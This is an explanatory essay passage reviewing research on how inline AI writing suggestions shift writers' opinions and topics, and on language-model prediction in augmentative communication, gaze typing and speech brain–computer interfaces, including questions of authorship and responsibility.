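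The suggestions may also have persuaded people with facts or arguments that were new to them. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation. If the arguments had gradually won people over, the posts should have moved towards the model's side as they went on, but the difference was already there in the first sentence. This isn't conclusive, because suggestions appeared while people were writing that sentence, and one good argument then could have affected the rest of the post. People can also learn from an argument without noticing that its source is biased.

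Social pressure seems less likely to have played a large part. Participants' comments in the 2023 experiment gave little sign that they felt obliged to agree with the model, even though most credited it with knowledge and expertise. Only 15% of those whose views its suggestions contradicted said it lacked these qualities.

### What the static list rules out

The group that read a list of the model's arguments before writing was included to test whether information alone could account for the shift in opinion. Their opinions moved less than those of people who saw the arguments as inline completions. Reading the arguments in advance therefore can't explain the full effect, and the difference must come from something about receiving them while writing. Information could still account for part of the shift.

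Several differences between the list and the completions could matter:

- *Timing.* People read the list before they started to write. The completions appeared throughout the task, so the last of them were fresher in people's minds when they answered the questionnaire.
- *Attention.* It is easy to skim a list. A completion appears at the cursor, where the writer is already looking, and she has to accept it, dismiss it or type past it.
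- *Fit.* The model wrote each completion to follow the writer's own words. An argument that continues her sentence may be more convincing, or feel more like her own, than the same argument in a list.
- *Use.* Tab puts the argument into her essay. After reading a list, she has to remember the argument and find words for it.

The comparison does not separate these. It also doesn't distinguish between dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning, since completions could have made the essays more one-sided, kept one side's arguments in writers' minds, or both. *Reactive Writers* reports that people often turned to the suggestions before they finished forming their own ideas, which fits all three explanations.

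Researchers could test whether opinions shift only when people can insert the suggested text by showing the same completions in a side panel with no way to insert them. If opinions shifted just as much, insertion would not be necessary. The shift among people who accepted no suggestions already suggests that it isn't, but those people may have typed some of the arguments in their own words. To rule that out, researchers would have to compare what those people wrote with what they had seen.

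### From biased models to ordinary ones

Both studies used models that consistently favored one side. Jakesch and colleagues wanted to find out whether such an influence was possible, and they expect most products to favor a side less strongly and less consistently. They had difficulty getting this effect with their first hidden instruction alone, because GPT-3's suggestions tended to follow the writer's position once she had made it clear. An ordinary completion may therefore be more likely to reinforce the view someone has begun to express than to push everyone in the same direction. Neither study tested whether this reinforcement makes people more certain of what they already think.

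Ordinary models are not neutral, though. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* measured biases in posts that models drafted from scratch, as well as in the improved posts described in the last section. It did not test whether the people using such tools changed their minds. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, by contrast, heavy use of a model made essays more neutral.

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied a situation closer to everyday practice. In it, 2,939 people wrote paragraphs of political opinion with and without help from one of three leading models. They could edit the assisted text and had to approve it, but readers still formed a distorted impression of the writers and their opinions. A tool can evidently misrepresent people's views even when they have checked the text. This finding is about the text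 and its readers, though, and the writers' own views may not have changed.

*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier study of German students who wrote peer reviews with AI help. Neither the suggestions nor the students' texts showed significant gender bias, as one would expect if a model must be biased to pass bias on. To test this idea, the paper compares a biased assistant, a neutral one and no assistant, using students' career plans in a laboratory supervised to prevent the use of other AI tools. In an online study, students in the group without suggestions could open a chatbot in another window, which would make the groups more alike and could hide part of an effect.

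### Paid participants and short sessions

The participants in both studies came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and had little at stake. Someone writing to her council about her own street would probably know more about the issue and care more about the outcome, so she might resist a suggestion more. But people answering a routine email may pay even less attention than people in an experiment.

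Requarth doubts that expertise offers much protection. In one of his examples, researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The prices influenced the agents' judgements as much as the students', but the agents were more likely to deny it. This is a reason not to assume that experienced writers are immune, although estimating the price of a house is different from forming a political opinion. Requarth acknowledges that nobody has yet tracked scientists over time to see whether AI changes their thinking in their own field.

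Each participant also wrote only one essay with the suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues argue that the experiment could therefore underestimate the effect in daily life, where people use the same model repeatedly and read what others have written with it. But repeated use could also teach people to ignore the suggestions, as many fast typists ignore the word bar, and a single session can't show which happens.

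It is also uncertain how far the results apply to other interfaces. If opinions shift because people write one-sided text, any interface that changes the text enough, including Dasher, could have a similar effect. But if the shift depends on reading complete arguments, a display of letters and short words should have much less influence. Jakesch and colleagues caution that a keyboard that suggests single words might produce different results.

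### Does the change last?

Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing task. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their experiment was probably temporary, but they did not measure how long it lasted. They later explained the study to participants and gave them a link to arguments on both sides. Williams-Ceci's experiments do not show how long the effect lasted either, because the opinions collected weeks earlier only establish where people started.

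Research on chatbots that argue with people directly has mixed results on whether changes in opinion last. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), conversations with AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points immediately afterwards, but by only 1.9 points at follow-up. The paper also tested requests for charitable donations and found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later. By contrast, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted at least 14 to 16 days. Only 47 people, with an average age of 22.6, completed that follow-up, so the much larger decline in the first study is stronger evidence.

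If the effect of inline completions faded at the same rate, about a seventh of it would remain, so a shift of half a point would shrink to less than a tenth of a point. This is a guess, because the rate comes from a different kind of interaction. People might remember arguments they wrote into their own essays longer than arguments they heard from a chatbot, or the shift might fade faster because nobody was trying to convince them.

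Naaman told Science News that changing an election result could take as few as 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. Elections can be that close, but to affect one, the shift would have to last until polling day and change how people vote, and the experiments didn't measure either.

No independent team seems to have published a replication by October 2026, but the Science Advances study repeated the basic finding with newer models, different issues and a better measure of people's initial opinions. A replication by other researchers would be more convincing, especially if it used an unmodified model and asked participants for their opinions again a month later.

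## Do writers keep their own judgement when they feel in control?

Writers who see inline completions usually judge each one for themselves, but they have much less say over which ideas they consider. Feeling in control of a text is a poor guide to how much the model has influenced it.

The fullest evidence comes from *Reactive Writers*, which combines interviews with an analysis of logs. Bhat and colleagues asked 19 people in the United States and Britain to write about whether social media is good for society, with suggestions from a model they had instructed to take one side. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed the text and suggestions on screen as they had appeared, pausing at particular moments to ask what the writer had been thinking and had planned to write. A replay helps people remember, but they may still give a tidy reason for something they did without much thought.

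The logs of 1,291 sessions came from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so analysing them gives a closer look at that experiment but does not independently replicate it. The interviews add new evidence because the interviewees were different people using a similar setup.

Bhat and colleagues call the pattern they found *reactive writing* and divide it into three stages. The writer starts by responding to an idea from someone or something else. In the classical account of composition, she instead searches her memory for something to say and then looks for the words.

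### Attention capture

Suggestions appeared after writers paused for about two seconds, but writers often pause to think. One interviewee was trying to frame a sentence when the model's sentence appeared. Another, a trained writer, stopped to compose the next thought and ended up reading the suggestion instead. A third pointed out that the model produced in a second what would have taken a person much longer, and that checking whether one agrees with a sentence is less work than inventing it.

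Judging by the logs, people who wrote alone spent an average of 269 seconds on their essays. Those with suggestions took about 31% of their text from the model but spent only about 7.5% less time, averaging 248 or 250 seconds depending on which side the model favoured.

Suggestions were on the screen for 109 to 112 seconds per session. They vanished as soon as the writer typed, so writers weren't typing during that time. Bhat and colleagues also simulated when suggestions would have appeared to people who wrote without them, based on when they paused, and got 72 seconds. The suggestions therefore seem to have made writers pause for at least 37 seconds longer.

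These figures fit the interviews, but the contrast between 31% and 7.5% exaggerates how much time writers lost to reading suggestions. Typing takes only part of the time spent on an essay, so accepting a third of the words wouldn't save a third of the time even if reading them were instant. Writers may also have spent some of the extra pauses thinking about the topic.

### Inclusion governed by agreement

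Once a suggestion appeared, writers went from asking "What do I think about this?" to asking "Do I agree with this?" Many needed little reason to agree. One interviewee accepted suggestions because they "didn't contradict" the planned argument. Others admired the prose, and some took its polish as a sign that the model knew the subject. Two read the first few suggestions in full but later began pressing Tab before they finished reading.

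One interviewee had meant to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The model suggested fake news, mental health and harassment, and the writer accepted these because they "weren't wrong". Accuracy is a good reason to accept a sentence, but it doesn't explain why the essay should be about harassment.

The interviewees nevertheless felt firmly in control, because they could reject any suggestion or change it later. One argued that the model had had no influence, since they had turned down some suggestions. Another saw in the replay that their essay had moved away from a neutral position but didn't mind, because they could easily have removed the text.

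That second person may have a point, because people often change their minds while they write, and an observer can't tell whether the neutral position or the later one was more considered. But a writer who could have undone a change did not necessarily decide to make it.

### Personalisation afterwards

In the last stage, writers personalised the text they had accepted by shortening it, replacing "however" with "but" and adding examples. One person deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. This careful edit weakened the claim, but the sentence was still based on the model's claim. The same person then added personal experience to explain how social media connects people, because the accepted sentences seemed too generic.

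Bhat and colleagues think this stage may help explain why writers' opinions shift toward those in the text. They cite research on self-persuasion, in which people are influenced more by arguments they develop themselves than by arguments they get from others. A writer who adds her own examples to support a point the model suggested is partly persuading herself.

### Suggested topics in text that people typed themselves

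If people personalise suggestions by elaborating on the ideas in them, the logs should show those ideas in sentences they typed as well as in text they accepted. To check this, Bhat and colleagues used language models to sort the essays and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness and contact with friends and family.

The two models' suggestions covered noticeably different topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical model's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in essays people wrote with it. The researchers then estimated how suggestions and essays were related, first for all the text and then for only the text writers had typed themselves.

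| Estimate | Whole essay | Text that writers typed themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in a topic's share of the text for each extra percentage point of the suggestions | 0.64 points | 0.24 points |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion about it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

Suppose that 20% of people would type something about loneliness without having seen a suggestion about it (odds of 1 to 4). The odds in the last row, 1.65 times as high, would then correspond to about 29% of people who had seen one. Each suggestion also went with about two extra words of the writer's own, so the relationship is modest for a single suggestion but could add up over an essay.

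Bhat and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and "not strictly causal", with good reason. All three estimates rely partly on comparisons between topics, and what to write is more obvious for some topics than for others. Writers and language models are both likely to mention friends when the topic is social media, even if neither influences the other. The writer may also influence the model, since its suggestions follow the text so far. The last two estimates also seem to count each writer once for every topic without allowing for these observations coming from the same person. If so, the results look more precise than they are.

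Part of the finding has firmer support because people were randomly assigned to groups. Those who wrote with the critical model devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than those who wrote alone, and there is no reason to think they would have done so anyway. However, this comparison includes suggested text that people accepted. A stronger test would compare only what people typed themselves with the critical model and with the favourable one. If those with the critical model typed more about addiction, the topic's popularity would be unlikely to explain the difference.

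### Film reviewers who noticed the bias, and those who didn't

Bhat had earlier led a smaller study with other colleagues, *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*. Fourteen students and recent graduates in India each watched two films and reviewed them in English, the first without suggestions and the second with inline completions. The researchers had trained the model, a version of GPT-2, on either positive or negative film reviews. The participants rated each film out of 10 before writing, talked to themselves as they wrote, and then explained their decisions while going through a recording of the session.

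Writers tended not to notice the bias when they shared it. One who gave a film the lowest rating compared the session to a conversation in which writer and model were "both hating on the movie together", and thought the suggestions were negative because the film was bad. Another, who rated a film 9 and used the positive model, did not notice the lack of critical suggestions until the researchers revealed the bias. By contrast, a writer who rated a film 1 noticed that the suggestions stayed positive no matter how negative the review became.

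Suggestions seem to have influenced people more when they differed mildly from the writer's opinion than when they differed starkly. One writer, who had given a film 5, began gently because it felt rude to open with criticism. After a series of negative suggestions, the writer was "convinced" that the film was bad, and thought the review would have been more positive without them. The writer also believed that the software searched for the film's title and that the suggestions therefore reflected opinion online, but the model was only continuing the last 50 words of the review.

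The same false belief affected writers differently. Another writer who held it had rated a film 4 and felt unqualified to be so harsh. This writer rejected many of the strongest suggestions and changed "the movie is just boring" to "the movie did get boring to watch".

The study had only 14 participants, so these cases show what can happen but not how often. All participants wrote the unaided review first, so some differences between a person's two reviews may come from practice or from the films.

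Reassuringly, the researchers in the study never saw a writer abandon an already formed idea for a suggested one, although writers did swap their own wording for the model's. Suggestions supplied ideas mostly when writers had none ready. But it isn't always clear whether an idea came from the writer or the model. One reviewer was about to describe a film's two main characters in general terms when the model suggested that they "were different from each other". The reviewer agreed and wrote a long sentence about how different they were.

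### What a veto over each suggestion leaves out

Suppose the resident commenting on the street closure knows five arguments for the plan and five against. She thinks four on each side are sound, and her comment has room for four arguments in total. If she writes alone and each sound argument is equally likely to come to mind, she will include two from each side on average.

Now suppose the suggestions contain only the five arguments in favour. She reads them all, rejects the one she thinks is wrong and accepts the other four. Her comment now supports the plan throughout, even though she used her veto properly and agrees with every sentence.

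A writer can reject suggestions one sentence at a time, but the balance of her comment depends on all its sentences together and on what she leaves out. If the suggestions favour a plan, she can keep their arguments out by rejecting them. To include arguments against the plan, she has to search her own memory, and the suggestions interrupt that search.

Even a rejected suggestion can change a text. One of the film reviewers thought a review should open with the plot and save opinions for later. After the reviewer typed the first few words, the model suggested saying that the film was one of the worst they had ever seen. The reviewer disagreed and typed that it was a pretty good film, and only afterwards noticed that the review now opened with an opinion. The reviewer had judged whether the suggestion was true but forgotten to consider whether an opinion belonged there yet.

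The resident could restore the balance by reading her finished comment and asking what is missing. Neither of Bhat's studies measured how often writers do this or how well it works.

### Where the feeling of control comes from

Knowing more about the software doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write cover letters with an assistant that sometimes suggested sentences containing spelling or grammar mistakes. Half the participants watched a short video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched a longer one that also explained how it worked.

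The people who had seen the explanation found the assistant easier to use, but their letters contained more errors (d = 0.67). They also accepted more of the flawed suggestions for the length of their letters. In interviews, participants' sense of control depended more on what the software let them do with suggestions than on how well they understood the software.

This result needs confirmation. A pilot with eight people had suggested the opposite, and the longer video may have tired its viewers. The analysis of the flawed suggestions was also exploratory. Still, most participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes, and some of those mistakes ended up in the text anyway. A missing argument would be harder to notice than a spelling mistake, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

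However, writers' sense of control depends partly on what the model does. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) cites research in which people felt less in control as AI support increased, and other research in which longer completions left writers less satisfied by undermining their independence. People also feel that a text is more their own when they have written more of it. Writers may therefore have a fair sense of how much text came from a model. They probably find it harder to notice a shift in topic, because the topic can shift even when they type most of the words.

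Writers can also steer a model through their own text. Some participants in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) described this as a way to keep control, since their earlier writing acted as a prompt. One of the film reviewers ignored almost all suggestions for the first two sentences so that later suggestions would have some of the reviewer's own text to build on.

This can work well when a model continues in the writer's direction, as ordinary completion tends to do. But in the 2023 experiment, hidden instructions kept steering the suggestions back to one side. Another film reviewer expected the model to pick up the opinion in the review and became annoyed when it didn't. Writers can't easily tell in advance whether a model will follow their opinion or has been instructed to favour one side.

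### Writers who resisted

Three of the 19 interviewees in *Reactive Writers* experienced the suggestions mainly as an intrusion. One noticed how positive they were and decided not to use them, but accepted a few out of curiosity. Another, who thought an opinion should draw on the writer's own life, found them unoriginal. The third, a trained writer, planned to start with an overview, but the model went straight to examples. This writer also typed fast to keep suggestions off the screen.

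Some of the other interviewees rejected claims that didn't match their experience. One said it was unfair to comment on something they had never been through. Describing writers as passive would overlook this independent judgement.

Resisting the suggestions sometimes changed what people wrote, too. The interviewee who had spotted the positive slant started to argue against the model's points, and another wrote about a suggested topic from the opposite side. Both kept their own opinions but took their topics from the model. A film reviewer who had begun by calling a film "okay-ish" was so irritated by the praise in the suggestions that they next wrote "this movie is not good", so the model's positive bias made the review more negative.

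Arguing back may well improve a comment, if the writer answers the best case for the other side. The resident might even welcome an opponent, as long as she still writes about the bus route.

Avoiding the suggestions altogether also has a drawback. The reviewer who toned down the remark about boredom also tried not to read suggestions while forming a thought, and hurried from one point to the next to stay ahead of them. Typing quickly to avoid interruption may protect writers' own ideas but leave them less time to think. Changing when and where suggestions appear could let them avoid interruption without rushing.

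### Are suggestions any different from books and conversation?

All writers take ideas from other people and texts. The first argument that occurs to the resident may have come from a leaflet about the street closure or a conversation with a neighbour. Ideas from elsewhere often improve a text. One interviewee wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the suggestions, and found that they helped to get the thinking started.

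Bhat and colleagues compare suggestions to news coverage, quoting Bernard Cohen's remark that the press may fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling people what to think about". Research on agenda-setting has found that the issues news organisations make prominent influence which issues the public considers important.

If outside influence is so ordinary, the fact that a suggested idea came from outside isn't enough reason to object to it. But suggestions reach the writer differently from other influences in some ways.

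One difference between an inline completion and a leaflet or a neighbour's opinion is timing. A resident puts the leaflet down before she starts to write, and her neighbour will usually let her finish a sentence, but an inline completion appears during the pause in which she might have found an idea of her own. The experiment on standardised testing suggests that the manner of delivery matters, since people's opinions shifted less when they read the model's arguments as a list before writing.

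The source of a completion is also harder to judge. The resident can see who published the leaflet and may know that her neighbour owns a shop on the street, but a completion has no visible author and continues her own sentence. As Jakesch and colleagues point out, a model may favour a view by accident, and the view may differ between users, products and situations. There may therefore be no one whose motives she could consider. The film reviewers guessed where the suggestions came from, and those who took them for public opinion had a mistaken reason to trust them.

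Writers may also forget which ideas were theirs. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that any involvement of AI made people worse at remembering where ideas came from, especially when the idea and its elaboration came from different sources. If the AI supplied the idea and the person elaborated it, the odds of naming the idea's source correctly were 95% lower. Someone who would otherwise be right 19 times out of 20 would then be right slightly less than half the time. Personalisation in reactive writing has the same split, since the writer elaborates an idea the AI supplied. People presumably also forget which friend gave them an idea, so a comparison with ideas from conversation would be useful.

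A model's suggestions differ only in degree from the influence of colleagues and leaflets, since some colleagues interrupt constantly and some leaflets hide who paid for them. A writer who finishes her draft, asks a model for objections and considers several of them is using it much as she might use a book. The comparison is weakest for an unrequested completion, because it appears before she has made up her mind and comes from a model whose leanings she doesn't know. A fair test would have a person offer some writers the same ideas at the same moments as the model does for others. Neither of Bhat's studies included this comparison.

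## What changes when a person can hardly write without the model?

Most writers in the experiments so far could ignore suggestions and type at their usual speed. For people who write by eye gaze, a single switch or a brain implant, writing without a language model can take so long that they miss the conversation. They gain more from a good prediction and lose more time when they reject a poor one.

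Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, put ordinary speech at over 150 words a minute and some augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) at about 2. At 2 words a minute, a ten-word reply takes five minutes. Many AAC users are faster, and *I, Robot?* gives their typical range as 12 to 18 words a minute. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, report that gaze typing is usually slower than 10.

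People who use speech-generating devices often compensate by keeping their turns to one or two words, as Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues report in *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship* (2025). In Communication Matters' *When the Conversation Doesn't Wait*, Gavin Clifton, an author who uses AAC, describes deleting what he has written because the conversation has moved on.

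Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) gradually takes away control of the muscles. In advanced ALS, losing the ability to communicate often determines whether a person continues or withdraws life-sustaining care, according to *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, a 2024 paper on a brain implant.

### Word prediction on a gaze or switch keyboard

Vertanen shows one gaze keyboard with five predicted words above the keys. It works like a phone's word bar, except that the user selects everything by looking at it. The user enters the first letters and picks a word, and the model supplies the ending.

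Others use a switch, which they might operate with a finger, a blink or a puff of air. In row-column scanning, the software highlights the rows of a grid one after another. The user presses the switch when the software reaches the right row, waits while it highlights each key in that row, and presses again at the right key. Adding predicted words to the grid also adds positions to wait for.

Vertanen calculated that offering five predictions could save a perfect user 60.5% of keystrokes, but real savings can be much smaller. Cai and colleagues worked with two experienced gaze typists, both men with ALS, whose usual keyboard had word prediction. One saved 23% of keystrokes on prepared sentences. The other's figure was −14%, meaning he made more selections than his text had characters, presumably because of corrections.

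A better model can also make the list harder to use. If the predictions ignore earlier words, "name" is always second on the list after "n", and a user can learn to look there. Using the previous three words raises the potential saving from 45.8% to 60.5%, but words then change position in the list. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) cites research in which predictions made some people faster and others slower, depending on how and when the predictions appeared and how people typed. The changing positions may be one reason for these mixed results.

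Somebody also has to choose which words the list may contain. Vertanen mentions the user's literacy level and whether to predict "naughty words". If the list leaves out swear words, an AAC user can still spell them, but swearing then takes even longer than other speech.

A user can see a wrong letter as soon as it appears. The first man took about 3.5 to 5 seconds per keystroke, so deleting a wrong letter and entering the right one would take him 7 to 10 seconds. If the software treats every letter as certain, the word he wants also disappears from the list until he corrects the letter. Other software allows for mistyped letters, much as autocorrect does. A wrong word can take longer to remove, and Frisch and colleagues note that corrections can take up most of a user's time.

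Nomon, a single-switch system, may need several presses to identify the option a person wants with enough confidence to select it. In a ten-session study, thirteen people without motor impairments selected pictures 35% faster with Nomon than with row-column scanning and made half as many corrections. But extra presses take physical effort, and offering more predictions can increase the number of presses needed per selection.

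### Expanding initials into whole sentences

With SpeakFaster, the system that Cai and colleagues tested, a person can enter a sentence by typing only the first letter of each word. To say "I saw him play in the bedroom", they would type "ishpitb".

1. He types "ishpitb". The software sends the letters and the conversation so far to a large language model, which returns five complete sentences.
2. If the right sentence is there, he selects the button beside it and the device speaks it aloud.
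3. If none of them is close, he chooses a word to spell. In the later version, "bedr" can be enough for the model to find "bedroom".
4. If a sentence has one wrong word, as in "I saw him play in the backyard", he selects "backyard". A second model then lists other words that start with b and fit the sentence.

He can also spell out every word, so the models can't stop him from writing a sentence, although the prototype had a limit of ten words. The table compares the two men's speeds in words per minute.

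| Setting | Usual gaze keyboard | SpeakFaster | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, prepared sentences | 4.05 | 6.54 | 61% |
| Laboratory, free conversation | 4.37 | 6.38 | 46% |
| Field study, free conversation | 8.1 | 10.4 | 29% |

The increase in free conversation in the laboratory was not statistically significant. The field study compared 27 phrases from test conversations with six months of the second man's everyday typing, so part of the difference may come from what he was writing.

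The man in the laboratory spent about 14.8 seconds per word on keystrokes with his usual keyboard. SpeakFaster added 5.2 seconds per word, mainly for reading and choosing predictions, but saved more than that in typing. Nineteen people who typed by hand saw no consistent benefit, because their keystrokes were already quick. On average, they were 13% faster with prepared sentences and 10% slower when they made up their own.

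The user has to read the options to find mistakes, which is slow. The man in the laboratory averaged 12.7 seconds to choose a sentence in prepared conversations and 21.2 seconds in free ones. Spelling "bedr" takes six selections, including two to open the word for editing. At his pace that takes 21 to 30 seconds, and he then has to read the new options. Replacing a word is quicker if the list contains the right one, but in free conversation he found it only 21% of the time.

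With SpeakFaster, the hand typists got between 2.5% and 2.9% of words wrong in prepared sentences, not significantly different from the rate with an ordinary keyboard. An earlier system that Vertanen describes shows why corrections matter. People typed "plseclltmrrw" for "please call tomorrow" and couldn't correct the software's mistakes. The error rate was 7.2%, which he calls "uncomfortably high".

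These rates cover only prepared sentences. In free conversation, only the user knows whether he settled for a sentence that was close to what he meant. The initials rule out most other sentences, but "I love it" and "I loathe it" have the same initials.

### Turning brain activity into words

A speech brain–computer interface (BCI) records activity in the part of the brain that controls speech while a person tries to talk. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed a man with ALS who used one at home. He averaged 56 words a minute with the implant, up from 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 through people expert at interpreting his speech.

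The man tries to say each word. He began by making sounds but switched to silent speech, which he found less tiring. Electrodes pick up his brain activity, and a neural network estimates the probability of each English speech sound every 80 milliseconds. Language models then search for the most likely sequence of words from a vocabulary of 125,000. Words appear on the screen as he goes. When he finishes, a large language model helps choose between the candidate sentences, so the final text may differ from what he first saw.

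The model here is a decoder, and like autocorrect it can replace an unusual word with a likelier one. But it doesn't suggest what to say next, since the user has to attempt the whole sentence himself.

A smaller vocabulary makes decoding easier but limits what a person can say. In 2023, *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* reported that a different participant's system got 9.1% of words wrong with a 50-word vocabulary and 23.8% with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The newer system got 0.8% wrong with the larger vocabulary when the man repeated sentences from a screen.

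His own conversations were harder to decode. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as correct straight away and corrected another 12.9%. He rated 26.1% as mostly correct, which for him meant that at least about two thirds of the words were right, and the remaining 7.7% as incorrect. The sentences averaged about 11 words, so if only 0.8% of words had been wrong and the errors had been evenly spread, about 92% of the sentences would have been perfect.

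Part of the gap comes from an older decoder that he used for most of the study. Fatigue, the topic and the speed of his speech also affected accuracy. He also rated strictly, and was supposed to mark a sentence as correct only if it matched exactly, so "cat" in place of "cats" would make it incorrect.

He notices errors by reading the screen, and can correct the text before the device speaks it aloud. He selects words and buttons with his gaze or a cursor he controls through the implant, and can also spell a word by attempting to say its letters. In the sentences he corrected, he changed an average of 1.3 words. A gaze selection takes half a second to a second, so even a small correction that needs several selections adds noticeably to a sentence that took 12 seconds to say. This may be one reason he left so many sentences only mostly correct. Another may be that listeners could probably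 work out what he meant.

Some mistakes are obvious, such as a request for "the premium waters for the anna doll". But he also marked "we were to understand or figure out in that moment" as incorrect, and a listener would have little reason to suspect that phrase was wrong. The researchers had no independent way to check his ratings.

These results come from one man, who had wires through his skull and used a bulky set of computers that he could not take out of the house. They show what a speech BCI can do in daily life, but other people may get different results.

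### What AAC users say

In *The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023), 12 AAC users tried language-model suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about themselves and asking for help. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but felt it was important that the phrases reflect their own style and preferences.

A model that favours likely text is poorly suited to humour, because jokes rely on surprise. *Why So Serious?* (2024) warns that heavy reliance on autocomplete could make it harder for AAC users to say something spontaneous. But a joke can also fail if it comes too late. According to *I, Robot?*, some participants in that research were willing to give up some authorship to be quicker, while others worried about authenticity and about AI changing how they saw themselves.

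Clifton says that the person who spelled out every sentence letter by letter, while the banter moved on, "wasn't the authentic me". He recently started using a tool that turns a few keywords into relaxed conversation. He also helps write songs, slowly and without generative AI, and he wants to decide for himself when to be fast and when to be slow.

Voice matters as well as wording. Frisch and colleagues cite research in which users often prioritized the quality and regional accent of a synthetic voice. *I, Robot?* describes how its lead author mostly does without a synthetic voice by typing in large letters on his phone and showing people the screen, so that his face can convey the tone.

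**Privacy** becomes harder to protect when a model learns to sound like its user. The same author logged seven months of his conversations to train a model. Because he knew the software was recording him, he avoided swearing and certain jokes. He then removed expressions he didn't want the model to produce on its own. The resulting model was "well-behaved" but lacked part of his personality. During three months of use, its output sometimes included intimate details in the wrong setting.

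*Aging Up AAC* (2024), which concerns autistic adults, reports that AAC users don't want a model to be given every conversation they have ever had. It recommends asking for consent and suggests that people might accept poorer predictions on sensitive topics. The man with the implant can turn on a privacy mode that stops the system saving his data. SpeakFaster raises the same privacy issue for the other person in a conversation, because it works better when the model has the earlier conversation. In simulations, initials alone were enough for about two thirds of sentences with that context, but only about half as many without it.

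Professionals and AAC users worry about authorship for different reasons. According to AssistiveWare's *Our sessions at Communication Matters 2025*, professionals worry that language models may alter or invent content, while AAC users worry about tone and about other people judging their authorship unfairly. *I, Robot?* cites research in which users feared that relying on AI-generated replies would make them look lazy or inauthentic.

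These accounts come mainly from people who can read, compare and edit suggestions. *I, Robot?* follows one man who types on a full keyboard and has only minor motor disabilities, so editing takes him much less effort than it would take a gaze typist. People who have difficulty with language or understanding may have quite different experiences.

### Does prediction give people a voice or speak for them?

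There is a strong case that prediction increases autonomy when a person would otherwise say nothing. The man with the implant kept working full-time. Once he could start the system without researchers present, he used it on 364 of the next 397 days, even though he had other ways to communicate. If someone like Clifton refused to use a model, he would keep his exact wording but miss some conversations.

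Griffiths and colleagues argue for caution by comparing some uses of language models to *facilitated communication*, a discredited technique in which a helper holds a person's hand over a keyboard or letterboard, supposedly to help them spell. In blinded tests, the messages overwhelmingly came from the helper.

They compare this with devices that answer without enough input from the user. They had ChatGPT play a device that listens to the other speaker and replies by itself. It agreed that rain can be gloomy and welcomed the idea of a pub crawl, without any information about whether the user liked either. In another example, somebody else could describe the user as a fan of Marvel comics and Manchester City, and the device would chat convincingly about both even if the description was wrong.

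The same kind of test, which facilitated communication fails, can help distinguish the systems in this section. The gaze typist entered prepared sentences with a language model that had access to the conversation so far but not to the sentence he was supposed to write. The man with the implant repeated words from a screen, and the decoder had to get them from his brain activity. A model might guess a predictable sentence without information from him, but it could not reach 99.2% accuracy on a wide range of sentences that way.

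Interfaces also differ in how much information a person supplies. Choosing one of four ready-made replies supplies at most log₂(4) = 2 bits, however long the reply is. Seven initials can supply up to 7 × log₂(26), or about 33 bits, though the real figure is lower because some letters are more common than others.

But authorship depends on more than the number of bits a person supplies. If a doctor asks whether to continue life support, the patient's "yes" or "no" supplies at most one bit, and the decision can still be entirely hers. That depends on whether the available answers include the one she wants, and whether she had a view before they appeared. Griffiths and colleagues point out that children who are still learning language may not have a finished thought for the device to express. They may need more time and experience to work out what they think, and a fluent suggestion can't replace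 either.

Other people have always helped to complete AAC users' messages. *SmartPredict* (Fried-Oken, Jakobs and Jakobs, 2018) describes an app in which a conversation partner who knows the subject adds suggestions to the word prediction, while the user keeps control of the message. A partner can also ask whether they have understood the user, or notice the user frown, and this exchange is missing when a device speaks a complete reply by itself.

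None of the AAC studies above compared what people said with and without suggestions in a way that could show an effect on their opinions. But slow writers have more reason to accept an imperfect suggestion, and Frisch and colleagues expect that tired users may accept longer predictions more often. A device that helps someone say what she means could therefore also lead her to settle for its wording when she is tired.

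The claim about autonomy has better evidence for systems in which the person specifies most of the sentence, for example by entering initials or attempting to speak. The worry that a system will say something the user didn't mean is most serious when the model generates complete replies, especially if the device speaks them before the user approves them.

### Who answers for an approved sentence?

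People often take responsibility for words they didn't write. A manager who signs a letter drafted by an assistant is normally still responsible for its wording. *I, Robot?* describes a similar pattern with AI, in which people don't feel that they own generated text but still present themselves as its authors.

It makes sense to treat AAC users the same way by default. If listeners could attribute any unwelcome sentence to the software, they could dismiss a complaint, a refusal or a declaration of love. Frisch and colleagues warn that partners may wrongly believe the AI controls a message. That mistake would take away some of the authority the device is supposed to give its user.

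Approval counts for less, however, when the alternatives take a lot of time or effort. Suppose a nurse asks whether a painkiller is working, and the device offers "Yes, much better, thank you". The patient feels only slightly better, but explaining this would take her several minutes, so she selects the reply. It is fair to hold her to saying that the drug helped, but less fair to hold her to "much", particularly if the nurse knew how the device worked and could have asked a short follow-up question. The developers are also responsible if the device routinely offers cheerful answers to questions about pain.

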